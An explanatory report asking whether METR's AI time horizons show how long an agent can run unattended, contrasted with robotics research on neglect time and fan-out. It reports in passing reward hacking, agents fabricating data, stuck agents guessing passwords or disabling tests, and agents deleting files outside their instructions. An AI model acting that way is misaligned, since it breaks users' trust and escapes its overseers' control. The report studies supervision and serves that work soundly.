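# Do AI time horizons show how long an agent can run unattended?

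## How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, where length means the time a skilled human needs for the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has kept a public chart of new models since. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs the loop.

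The chart gives time horizons in minutes and hours, so a reader might use it to decide how long to leave an agent alone before checking on it. A time horizon of four hours would seem to mean that the agent can be left for four hours. CodeSOTA's *Time Horizon* even defines the term this way, as how long an agent can work before it needs human correction.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the time an agent spends on the task doesn't enter the calculation. In the questions and answers that accompany its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time that current agents can act autonomously. A METR researcher who worked on the original paper later listed this misreading first in a note on common ones, and suggested describing a time horizon instead as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can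 replace with a 50% success rate. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, gives the same warning. Some people still misread the figure. When METR updated its chart in November 2026, MIT Technology Review remarked that people had often misinterpreted the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

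Still, the misreading is understandable, and we need to go through the measurement to see how much of it is right. In this report, a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the moment it stops. An intervention is any human input after the start that corrects, redirects, answers or stops the agent.

### The tasks and the people who set their length

The original measurement, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks. HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, supplied 97 of them. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. The other 66 were new single-step tasks of 30 seconds or less, which METR needed because the oldest models fail at everything longer. In January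 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and named the result Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update published in November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

One task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks takes eight hours and involves writing custom graphics processor code to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of a thirtyfold gain. Each HCAST task comes with written instructions, some starter files and a program that computes the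 score. METR designs the tasks so that a competent outsider can do them with the materials provided.

METR pays people to do a task to find out how long it takes. These people, called baseliners, are professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. In the original study, they also worked in the same software environment and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating one another's times. METR recorded their screens to catch cheating.

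METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. David Rein, who works on the measure at METR, said in an interview that some people take much longer than others, and METR doesn't want the slow ones to dominate the estimate (Filan, 2026, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). In the note cited here, a METR researcher estimates that ordinary averages would be only about 25% higher.

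Leaving out failed human attempts matters more. In the original paper, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the others don't count. Kwa and colleagues argue that people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom, lack of expertise, or a pay scheme that made it worthwhile to give up early and move on to an easier task. But they concede that long tasks are probably rated too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) put the failed attempts back into the calculation, which raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

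METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that it rates at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The hours in a time horizon are therefore uncertain even before an agent attempts any task.

### Six runs, and a score at the end

METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each new model, then runs the model six independent times on each task in the main suite. In the simplest scaffold Kwa and colleagues used, the model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. Another scaffold, Triframe, has the model draft a plan and propose six commands, three that are based on the plan and three that are not. The model scores each proposal twice, and the scaffold executes the one with the best average score.

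The agent gets no help during a run. It either finishes the task or doesn't within a limit on time and a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

A program then scores the result. Many tasks are pass or fail. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. On the RE-Bench problems, the threshold is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. People check the runs only after they are scored, to look for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR's software and staff who read through the runs flag suspicious ones, and several reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

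### From passes and failures to a number of hours

At this point METR has, for each agent, a long list of passes and failures on tasks of known length. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h₅₀ − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task length and p(t) is the predicted chance of success. The fit gives two numbers for each agent, h₅₀ and b. The 50% time horizon, h₅₀, is the task length at which the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is exactly one half. The slope, b, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. (Kwa and colleagues write the formula with a plain logarithm. Using base 2 only rescales b and makes it easy to count in doublings.) The fit gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks. In a family of nine,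 each task counts as a third of a task, so the family counts as three.

Suppose an agent has h₅₀ = 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings below four hours, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−1.2), about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above four hours, so the chance of success is about 23%.

| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
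| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

A four-hour horizon means that the agent has a 50% chance of success on four-hour tasks. Every doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, e^−0.6 or about 0.55, so there is no sudden drop at four hours. METR also uses the curve to find the task length at which the chance of success is 80%, which is much shorter. It doesn't attempt this for 99% because it doesn't have enough tasks.

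The 50% describes success across tasks of a given length, and an agent's chance of success on any one of them is usually much higher or lower. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied between runs on the remaining third. A person with a particular two-hour job can't tell from the horizon which group the job belongs to, and if it's one the agent always fails, trying again won't help.

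The fitted curve can be a poor match for a model's results at a particular task length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on roughly 60% of the tasks between one and two hours. The model scored zero on tasks of two to four hours, a range with only six tasks by the critic's count, and those failures pulled the whole curve to the left. A METR employee replied that many other curves fit the data reasonably well and that all of them show horizons growing over the years. That seems right as a defense of the trend, but an estimate of how one agent will do on a 90-minute job does depend on the shape of the curve.

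In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested whether a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs for it. They fitted a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for the AI. So raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

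### What counts as one task

METR counts solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people (or parallel copies of the agent) could split the work among them. An agent with a one-hour horizon therefore can't show a longer one this way. The parts of a single task, in METR's sense, have to depend on one another. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

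This is a sensible definition for measuring difficulty, but it separates the horizon from the question of when to check on an agent. The agent from the example above might work on the thousand maths problems unattended for days, and it would get about 230 of them wrong. How long an agent keeps running depends on how much work is in its queue, while the horizon is relevant only to the longest task in the queue that can't be split.

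### Whose hours, and in which subject

METR's baseliners are skilled in their field but have never seen the project before. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project well can take much less time.

Kwa and colleagues tested this on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. On the issues that both groups attempted, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes, but the agents rarely made any progress on it. Overall, the agents did about as well as you would expect from the contractors' times, and worse than you would expect from the maintainers' times. The sample is tiny and the models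 are now old, but the result means that an experienced developer who compares the horizon with how long a job would take her, rather than how long it would take a contractor, will expect too much of the agents.

The time horizon depends even more on the subject of the tasks. Rein told Filan that METR chose software tasks because the dangers it worries about most involve software and AI research, AI developers concentrate on those fields, and a program can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks from other fields. Where results for single tasks weren't available, it estimated the horizon from the overall success rate, which on METR's own suite usually gives a result within 25% of the full calculation. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where the agent has to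 look at a screen and find its way around, were 40 to 100 times shorter, which the METR researcher's note attributes to causes such as poor perception. If an agent had a four-hour horizon on software and the ratio held, its horizon for clicking through a web form would be somewhere between two and a half and six minutes.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

Even within software, METR's tasks are less messy than most paid work. The instructions are clear, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. Hardly any task has a penalty for a single mistake.

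Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work messy, such as a changing environment, a resource the agent can use up, or mistakes that can't be undone. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point per property. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On the HCAST tasks, each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than task length alone would predict. Agents had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the less messy half, so messiness seems to lower success rates without stopping progress. But nobody has data from the messy end of the scale, where a lot of ordinary office work probably falls.

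In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares scoring by a program, which checks whether code works, with review by a colleague who has to maintain the code and so checks a good deal more. METR took 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each had taken a human maintainer between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to resolve them on its own. METR scored the attempts with the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw, and then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand to judge whether the project could accept them without substantial further work.

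The agent succeeded 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points, when scored by the tests. Reviewers checked 15 submissions by hand and found none acceptable as it stood, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had gaps in the documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring a submission up to standard. For submissions that had passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, or about a third of the time the original job took.

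The zero is weak evidence that the agent never produces acceptable work, because an agent whose work was acceptable 18% of the time would still get 15 rejections in a row about once in twenty tries. The repair times are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects, both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic scaffold with a model that is now old. One of the METR researchers cautioned that the results were small and that the absolute numbers shouldn't be taken too seriously.

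The same pattern appeared in a larger sample, though. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) describes a METR follow-up from March 2026 that covered 296 AI-generated changes. Many of them passed the benchmark's tests but still fell short of what maintainers would accept. According to a summary on daily.dev, the reasons for rejection included poor code quality and damage to unrelated code. The summary adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would. That is a fair point in the agents' defence, but an agent running unattended doesn't get that chance either.

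There seems to be a similar gap inside AI companies. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research assignments without human intervention, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. METR's chart had already reached horizons above 16 hours, where METR calls its own measurements unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats data of this kind as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in real work. The comparison is loose because the tasks and models differ and OpenAI is grading itself, but those problems alone can't easily explain such a wide gap.

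### Every METR run is already unattended

A time horizon is relevant to whether an agent can be left alone, because the agents in METR's tests work alone. According to the METR researcher's note, no task in the suite involves back-and-forth between the agent and a human. For every pass in the data, an agent went from instruction to finished answer without intervention, and p(t) is the predicted chance that an unattended run on a task of length t will pass. For someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a well-specified software job, that is relevant evidence, and better than most of what else is available.

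A time horizon describes which tasks get finished, not how long someone can keep working. Kwa and colleagues used the same method to calculate the human baseliners' 50% horizon and got about an hour and a half. The baseliners were skilled professionals whom METR was paying to work for up to eight hours at a stretch. Kwa and colleagues think the figure is too low, because many people gave up early to move on to better-paid tasks. But even if it were accurate, it wouldn't mean that the baseliners needed supervision every 90 minutes.

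The scoring also leaves out the information a supervisor would most want. An agent gets a zero whether it goes wrong in the third minute or at the last step. A bad run on a company's live database could do much more damage than the same run in a test environment, where it only uses some of METR's computing time, but the two would look identical in the curve.

Kwa and colleagues read a small sample of failed runs by hand. In 12 of 31 failed runs by an agent built on GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, which a person checking halfway through would have noticed at once. Only two of 32 failed runs by the later model o1 followed that pattern. In 16 others, the agent abandoned the task partway and submitted either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. The problem in those 16 runs was that the agent stopped too soon, not that it ran too long without supervision,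 and anyone who checked later would have found the work already submitted.

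## How robotics researchers define and measure neglect time

Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have had a measure of how long a person can leave a machine alone. Robots were becoming capable enough that one operator might run several at once, and a group at Brigham Young University wanted to work out how many. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time as the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the operator must then spend bringing the robot to peak performance.

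Both are clock times. Neither measures how long a person would need to do the robot's job, so you can't work out a neglect time from a time horizon.

### The neglect curve

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the idea with a simple robot. The user gives the robot a compass direction and a distance, and it drives that way until it has covered the distance or reached a rock or a tree. Its effectiveness at any moment is its speed toward its target. For a single leg of the journey, a plot of effectiveness against the time since the user last paid attention is flat until the robot stops, then drops straight to zero.

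The distance to the next obstacle varies, so the robot stops sooner on some legs than on others, and averaging its effectiveness over many legs gives a smooth downward slope called the neglect curve. If stopping times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 15, about 90% of robots are still driving at full speed after 41 seconds and the rest have stopped, so average effectiveness is 90%. After 60 seconds it is 50%. Neglect time is the point where the curve crosses the lowest effectiveness the operator will accept, which is 41 seconds for an operator who requires 90% and 60 seconds for one who accepts 50%. Each robot in this example is either driving at full speed or stopped, so none ever runs at 90%, and the curve shows only the expected effectiveness of an unattended robot.

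The operator also has to come back a little before the crossing, because performance can keep falling while she works out where the robot is and what it has been doing. Crandall and colleagues count this switching interval as part of the neglect time.

The curve depends on the surroundings as well as on the robot. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a bigger world with thousands more rocks and trees doesn't change the curve if the number of obstacles per unit of area stays the same. More obstacles in the same area make the robot stop sooner. Crandall and colleagues also count junctions, since a robot in a building with many corridors has more chances to take the wrong one. A neglect time therefore applies only to a robot in a particular kind of environment, and it can be much shorter in a harder one.

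Crandall and colleagues sketch the curve for different kinds of control:

- Under teleoperation, where a person steers the robot directly, performance can be excellent but collapses almost as soon as the person looks away.
- Under point-to-point control, the operator gives one instruction at a time, such as "turn left at the next intersection". Performance declines gradually as the robot uses up its instructions.
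- A fully autonomous robot has a flat curve, because its performance doesn't depend on the operator at all, but in 2005 that flat line usually sat lower than the peak of a robot under human control.

If the operator's threshold is below the flat line, the neglect time has no limit. If the threshold is above the line, the neglect time is zero because the robot is never good enough. Greater autonomy therefore frees time only for operators who can accept the quality of work that comes with it.

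### Timing the robot or timing its user

Olsen and Goodrich give two ways to measure neglect time. One is to put the robot at a random spot, give it a random goal, leave it alone and time it until its effectiveness drops below the threshold. This result depends only on the robot and the difficulty of the surroundings. The other is to watch people use the robot and record the time from each instruction until the robot drops below the threshold or the user gives it a new instruction, whichever comes first.

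Timing people this way also measures how much they trust the robot. If a robot can work alone for 30 minutes, its measured neglect time will be 5 minutes with a nervous user who steps in every 5 minutes, and 20 minutes with a relaxed user who steps in every 20. Records of how long coding agents work between user messages have the same problem.

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried the leave-it-alone test, in which the user doesn't intervene, but it consistently gave neglect times far longer than any they saw in practice. Videotapes of the sessions showed that the times were shorter in practice because users could see on the map when a robot was heading into a dead end, and redirected it long before it got stuck. Users also didn't trust the robots to get round small obstacles, so they set nearer goals than the robots could have handled.

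Some of those early interventions wasted the user's time, but others were good supervision. A robot driving quickly into a dead end scores well on current effectiveness even though it is making the overall job longer, so a test that waits for it to stop counts the whole detour in its favor. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, the time from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. It was easier to measure and fitted their data better. But a robot can be active while its user watches it the whole time, so activity time doesn't show that the user could have left it unattended.

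### Experiments with a second task

To draw a neglect curve, a researcher needs robots that people have actually neglected for known lengths of time. Crandall and colleagues gave the operators something else to do so that they would neglect the robots.

In the main experiment, 40 students with no experience of the robots steered simulated ones through mazes toward a goal. An operator could work with a robot for as long as she liked. When she clicked a button to finish, the software locked her out of that robot for a random length of time. Meanwhile she ran a second robot, or did two-digit addition and subtraction if both were locked. Because the software set the length of each lockout, the operators' trust in the robots didn't affect the timing, though it may have affected the instructions they left.

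The students used three control schemes. In Teleop they steered with a joystick, in P2P they told the robot what to do at the next intersection, and in Scripted they dropped a series of waypoints on a map. Each student did three ten-minute sessions. Of the 120 sessions, 15 used Teleop, 48 used P2P and 57 used Scripted. The lockouts lasted from 5 to 30 seconds for P2P and from 10 to 60 seconds for Scripted. *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2003), an earlier paper on the same experiment, explains that Teleop operators had little reason to stop steering, so the software took the robot away from them after ten seconds.

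Performance was how fast the robot was getting closer to its goal, divided by how fast it would do so at top speed on the shortest path. The top speed was 30 inches per second, so a robot getting 15 inches closer each second scored 0.5, and one driving away from its goal scored below zero. The software also rated the complexity of the robot's surroundings from 0 to 1.

At a complexity of 0.35, a Scripted robot that had gone 30 seconds without attention was still performing at about 40% of capacity. Robots under the other two schemes were at zero or close to it. Teleop was the quickest to recover, reaching its peak within a few seconds of the operator's return, while the others took about ten seconds longer. To keep average performance at around 0.30, an operator had to give a Teleop robot nearly constant attention, and a P2P robot much more than a Scripted one. (Crandall and Goodrich, who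 set their threshold at half of peak performance, also found that Scripted needed the least frequent attention.)

The result changed somewhat outside the simulator. Crandall and colleagues took a Pioneer II robot into a condemned building, built a maze from boxes, and had eight students drive the robot, with Tetris as the second task. P2P now reached higher performance than Scripted, but its performance still decayed much faster, so Scripted still tolerated neglect better. The robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so a waypoint on the map didn't always match the right place on the floor. Scripted had looked better overall in the simulator, but that was no longer clear in the building.

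### How many robots one person can run

With both times in hand, the number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage, called fan-out, is:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If each robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of attention, an operator can attend to three others while the first works alone, so she can run four in total. When the robots differ, each one's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others.

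Crandall and colleagues tested whether curves measured this way could predict a team's performance. Using curves from 13 people, they predicted how quickly an operator with three robots would collect nine goals, for every mix of P2P robots and robots with a more autonomous scheme. They then compared the predictions with the results of 24 other people. The predictions were close in simple mazes, and they ranked the team designs almost correctly in all the mazes. In complex mazes with mostly P2P robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They had more work than they could handle, so they parked robots in different regions and ignored each one until a goal appeared nearby. The formula didn't account for this because it assumes that every robot needs regular service.

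Olsen and Wood measured fan-out directly by giving each user 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could run, and counting how many were moving on average. Eight people raced for cash prizes with three types of robot: one that stopped at any obstacle, one that bounced off obstacles, and one that planned a path around whatever it could sense nearby.

| Robot | Average number moving, 35% obstacles | Average number moving, 22% obstacles |
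|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Clearing away about a third of the obstacles helped the planning robot most. It made little difference to the one that stopped at everything.

Fan-out is calculated from averages, so it doesn't account for moments when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, estimates operator load from the times of a single robot. On one task the robot ran for 2,472 seconds and needed 21 seconds of intervention, so ten such robots would take up 8.5% of an operator's time. At that ratio, one person could in theory serve more than a hundred robots. But the study didn't run ten robots together, and *Reverse to Advance* acknowledges that its estimate puts no upper limit on how many robots could need help at once or how long they might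 wait.

### When a longer neglect time is no improvement

Olsen and Goodrich warn that the easiest way to lengthen a robot's neglect time is to slow it down. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its user can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done.

Activity time and the number of robots a user can keep moving can be misleading measures of performance when robots differ in speed. When Olsen and Wood raised the speed of the bouncing robot from 3 to 15, its activity time fell by 70%, and the average number of robots a user kept moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6. But the total ground covered per unit of time, calculated by multiplying the speed by the number of robots moving, nearly doubled, from about 13 to about 24. Similarly, moving a software agent to a slower server would increase its neglect time without getting more work done.

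Olsen and Goodrich also warn that longer neglect can make each interaction harder. They imagine a robot that accepts its orders as statements in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders would take so much effort that the user ends up worse off. They measure this by the share of the user's time that a robot takes up, which is interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Suppose a robot runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, which is 20% of the user's time. A new version runs for 40 minutes but needs 12, because the user has more to catch up on and takes longer to plan the next instructions. The new version takes up 23% of the user's time, so fan-out drops from 5 to 4.3 even though neglect time has doubled.

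Catching up on what a machine has done matters most when one person runs many machines. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of understanding a robot's situation again after time away is probably the main limit on fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once, however capable the robots become. This limit seems likely to apply to software agents too, since eight hours of changes to a program take longer to review than twenty minutes' worth.

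More than twenty years after those first papers, Goodrich helped revise the formula. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) argue that neglect time had always mixed up how long a robot can cope on its own with how long its user thinks it can. They measure the two separately. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the user's estimate of that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. As they predicted, both older formulas overestimated fan-out in their experiment.

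*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same improvement in a different test setting. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) concludes from three experiments that the number of robots a person can run depends on how well the robots' ability matches the person's habits of attention, and that more autonomy alone won't raise that number. If this also holds for software agents, a better agent won't save its users much time until they learn how far they can trust it.

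### When stepping in does harm

All of this assumes that a machine gets worse the longer someone ignores it. For swarms of robots, that isn't always true.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots around a field to find targets. When the operator sends a new heading, each robot gets it slightly wrong, and the robots correct these errors by repeatedly averaging their direction with their neighbours'. This takes time, and every new command brings the errors back, so waiting between commands can help. Walker and colleagues call this benefit neglect benevolence.

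The evidence is indirect. In one condition, the researchers delayed all signals by ten seconds each way, so operators had to wait to see what a command had done. Operators sent about 18 heading commands instead of 28, and the swarm held together better. But they also found fewer targets, 16.7 on average against 19.9 without the delay. With a display that predicted where the robots would be, they found 18.9, which wasn't significantly different from the number found without the delay. So waiting kept the swarm together better, but the experiment doesn't show that it helped operators find more targets.

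The mathematical evidence for neglect benevolence is stronger. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for the best moment to send a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close to the best timing. A coding agent may be in a similar position halfway through a large rewrite, when the program is broken but will work again if the agent finishes. Someone who checks then and orders a repair could make things worse.

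### What would count for a software agent

The maze experiments worked because researchers could measure a robot's progress toward its goal at every moment. Crandall and Goodrich say that performance is often easy to measure once a task is finished but difficult to measure partway through, and they left such tasks to future work. Most software jobs are like this, since a program that is 80% written may still be useless, and people judge the agent mostly on its final output.

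Without a performance curve, a supervisor can't use a threshold to define neglect time. She can instead choose an event that would make her wish she had been there, and define neglect time as the expected time until it happens. There are three plausible candidates.

**The agent stops or asks.** This is the closest match to the robot standing in front of a rock, and the easiest to record. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), researchers who wanted a coding agent to run for tens of hours found that the model frequently said it was done and waited for another message, so they had to send an automatic reply each time telling it to continue. After a few hours the agent also became less active and often fell into idling loops, so they restarted it every hour. An idling agent should count as stopped here, even though it hasn't formally stopped.

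Neglect time is harder to measure when an agent should stop and doesn't. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on software repairs in sabotaged environments, for instance by making the files read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agent's own tool outputs were enough to establish this in 98.6% of runs. That took about 7.5 of the 80 allowed steps on average across the faults studied, yet a third of the agents used all 80. Timing those runs to their end would give a long neglect time made up mostly of wasted work, so it is better to record when outside help became necessary. Stopping too early is also a failure, since some of the faults cleared on a second try. Giving the agents a tool for calling a human cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%.

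**The agent makes an error it will not repair.** Agents fix many of their mistakes, so this event is the first mistake that would remain at the end of the run if nobody stepped in. *Failure as a Process* (2026) takes this approach to coding agents, looking for the step at which an error becomes unrecoverable and how long it stays hidden. This event is the most closely tied to the quality of the finished work. It is also the hardest to observe, because someone has to let the run finish and then trace the failure back to its start. When the error happens, the agent may, like the robot driving briskly into a dead end, appear to a supervisor to be making good progress.

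**The agent acts outside its instructions.** An agent can complete its task and still delete files nobody mentioned. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, treat this as a problem of authorization, not ability, and built 500 harmless-looking scenarios to test for it. They found that when the prompt states what the agent may touch, the test no longer measures whether the agent can infer those limits. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets the limit at what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. It scores how far an agent exceeded that limit separately from how serious and reversible the consequences were. A supervisor might make the same distinction, and ignore a stray comment in a file but count a deleted backup.

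One event can lead to another. Chen and colleagues looked for actions such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, and every one they detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. The neglect time measured for a run can also vary widely depending on which event is used. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at minute 20 that it never repairs, deletes an unrelated file at minute 50, and reports at minute 90 that it has finished. That run could count as 20, 50 or 90 minutes of successful neglect, and the user who left it alone probably thinks it was 90.

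## Converting human task time into an agent's running time

A time horizon is measured in hours of a skilled person's work and neglect time in hours on the clock, so to compare them you need to know how fast the agent works. The speed ratio is the task length divided by the agent's running time, which is the clock time the agent spends working on the same task. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in 30 minutes has a speed ratio of 4.

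Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and the ratio of human time to agent time on long tasks is 4. The agent will finish a 12-hour task in about 3 hours. If a user mistakes the horizon for running time and stays away for 12 hours, the agent will be idle for about nine of them, and there is only a 50% chance that its work will be correct.

The ratio of 4 is an assumption. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Agents can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Many also write code faster than people. METR doesn't publish an exact figure because running time varies greatly with the company that serves the model and with the agent's setup.

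### Measured speed ratios

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded 48 professionals and four agents doing the same 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. But their work was worse, and they sometimes made up data to produce a plausible result, so some of the speed probably came from not doing the whole job.

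The ratio was much higher on the tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations, which take an expert seven hours on average, according to Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts the expert's time at 404 minutes and GPT-5's at about 4.5 minutes, a ratio of roughly 90. Reviewing the draft takes an expert another 109 minutes, which limits the overall speedup to 3.6. When the expert also has to redo the drafts that fail, the speedup drops to between 1.12 and 1.39.

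Agents that have to navigate a screen are often slower than people. On the everyday online tasks in *ClawBench* (2026), the median human took 266 seconds and an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 593. The fastest agent setup in *ComponentBench* (2026), a set of short computer-use tasks, took 3.7 times as long as a person, and the slowest took 21.5 times as long.

| Source | Work | Speed ratio |
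|---|---|---|
| Lijo | GPT-5 drafting professional work | about 90 |
| Wang and colleagues | Office tasks, four agents | about 8.5 |
| *ClawBench* | Everyday online tasks, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 |
| *ComponentBench* | Short computer-use tasks | 0.05 to 0.27 |

A 12-hour task would take an agent eight minutes at the highest of these ratios and more than a day at 0.45. A ratio from short web errands isn't a sound basis for estimating how long a 12-hour programming job would take, but the spread shows why you can't predict when an agent will finish from its horizon alone.

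The ratio can differ a lot between agents, even on identical tasks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 took 17.5, although their work passed similar shares of the hidden tests (65% and 61%). Server speed also affects running time. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which timed agents on 50 computer tasks, an Opus model finished faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra despite generating more text. If both had generated 100 tokens a second, Astra would have been faster.

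The scaffold may also affect running time more than it affects the horizon. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), replacing METR's own scaffold with Anthropic's Claude Code did not significantly change the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. Raising the token limit from 8 million to 32 million also barely changed it. But Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Claude Fable 5.1 typically ran 1.7 times as long in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, as in Claude Code, though a change of provider may explain part of the difference.

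METR's "several times faster" applies only to tasks that agents complete, and at the 50% horizon half the runs fail. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents on the analysis of biological images, the worst runs lasted a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for the good ones. If failures on our 12-hour task also took twice as long as successes, the average run would last four and a half hours instead of three. But a long run isn't necessarily failing. *BIABench* found no link between time and score among runs of the same task, so the worst runs probably took longer because their tasks were harder. In *ClawBench*, Sonnet 4.6's failed runs were shorter than its successful ones.

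The ratio probably also changes with task length. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents took more steps on tasks that take people longer, but the relationship was loose. About four-fifths of the tasks that take people under half an hour took agents more than 150 steps. If each step takes about the same time, a ratio measured on short tasks will be too low for long ones.

### Long runs on short tasks, and short runs on long ones

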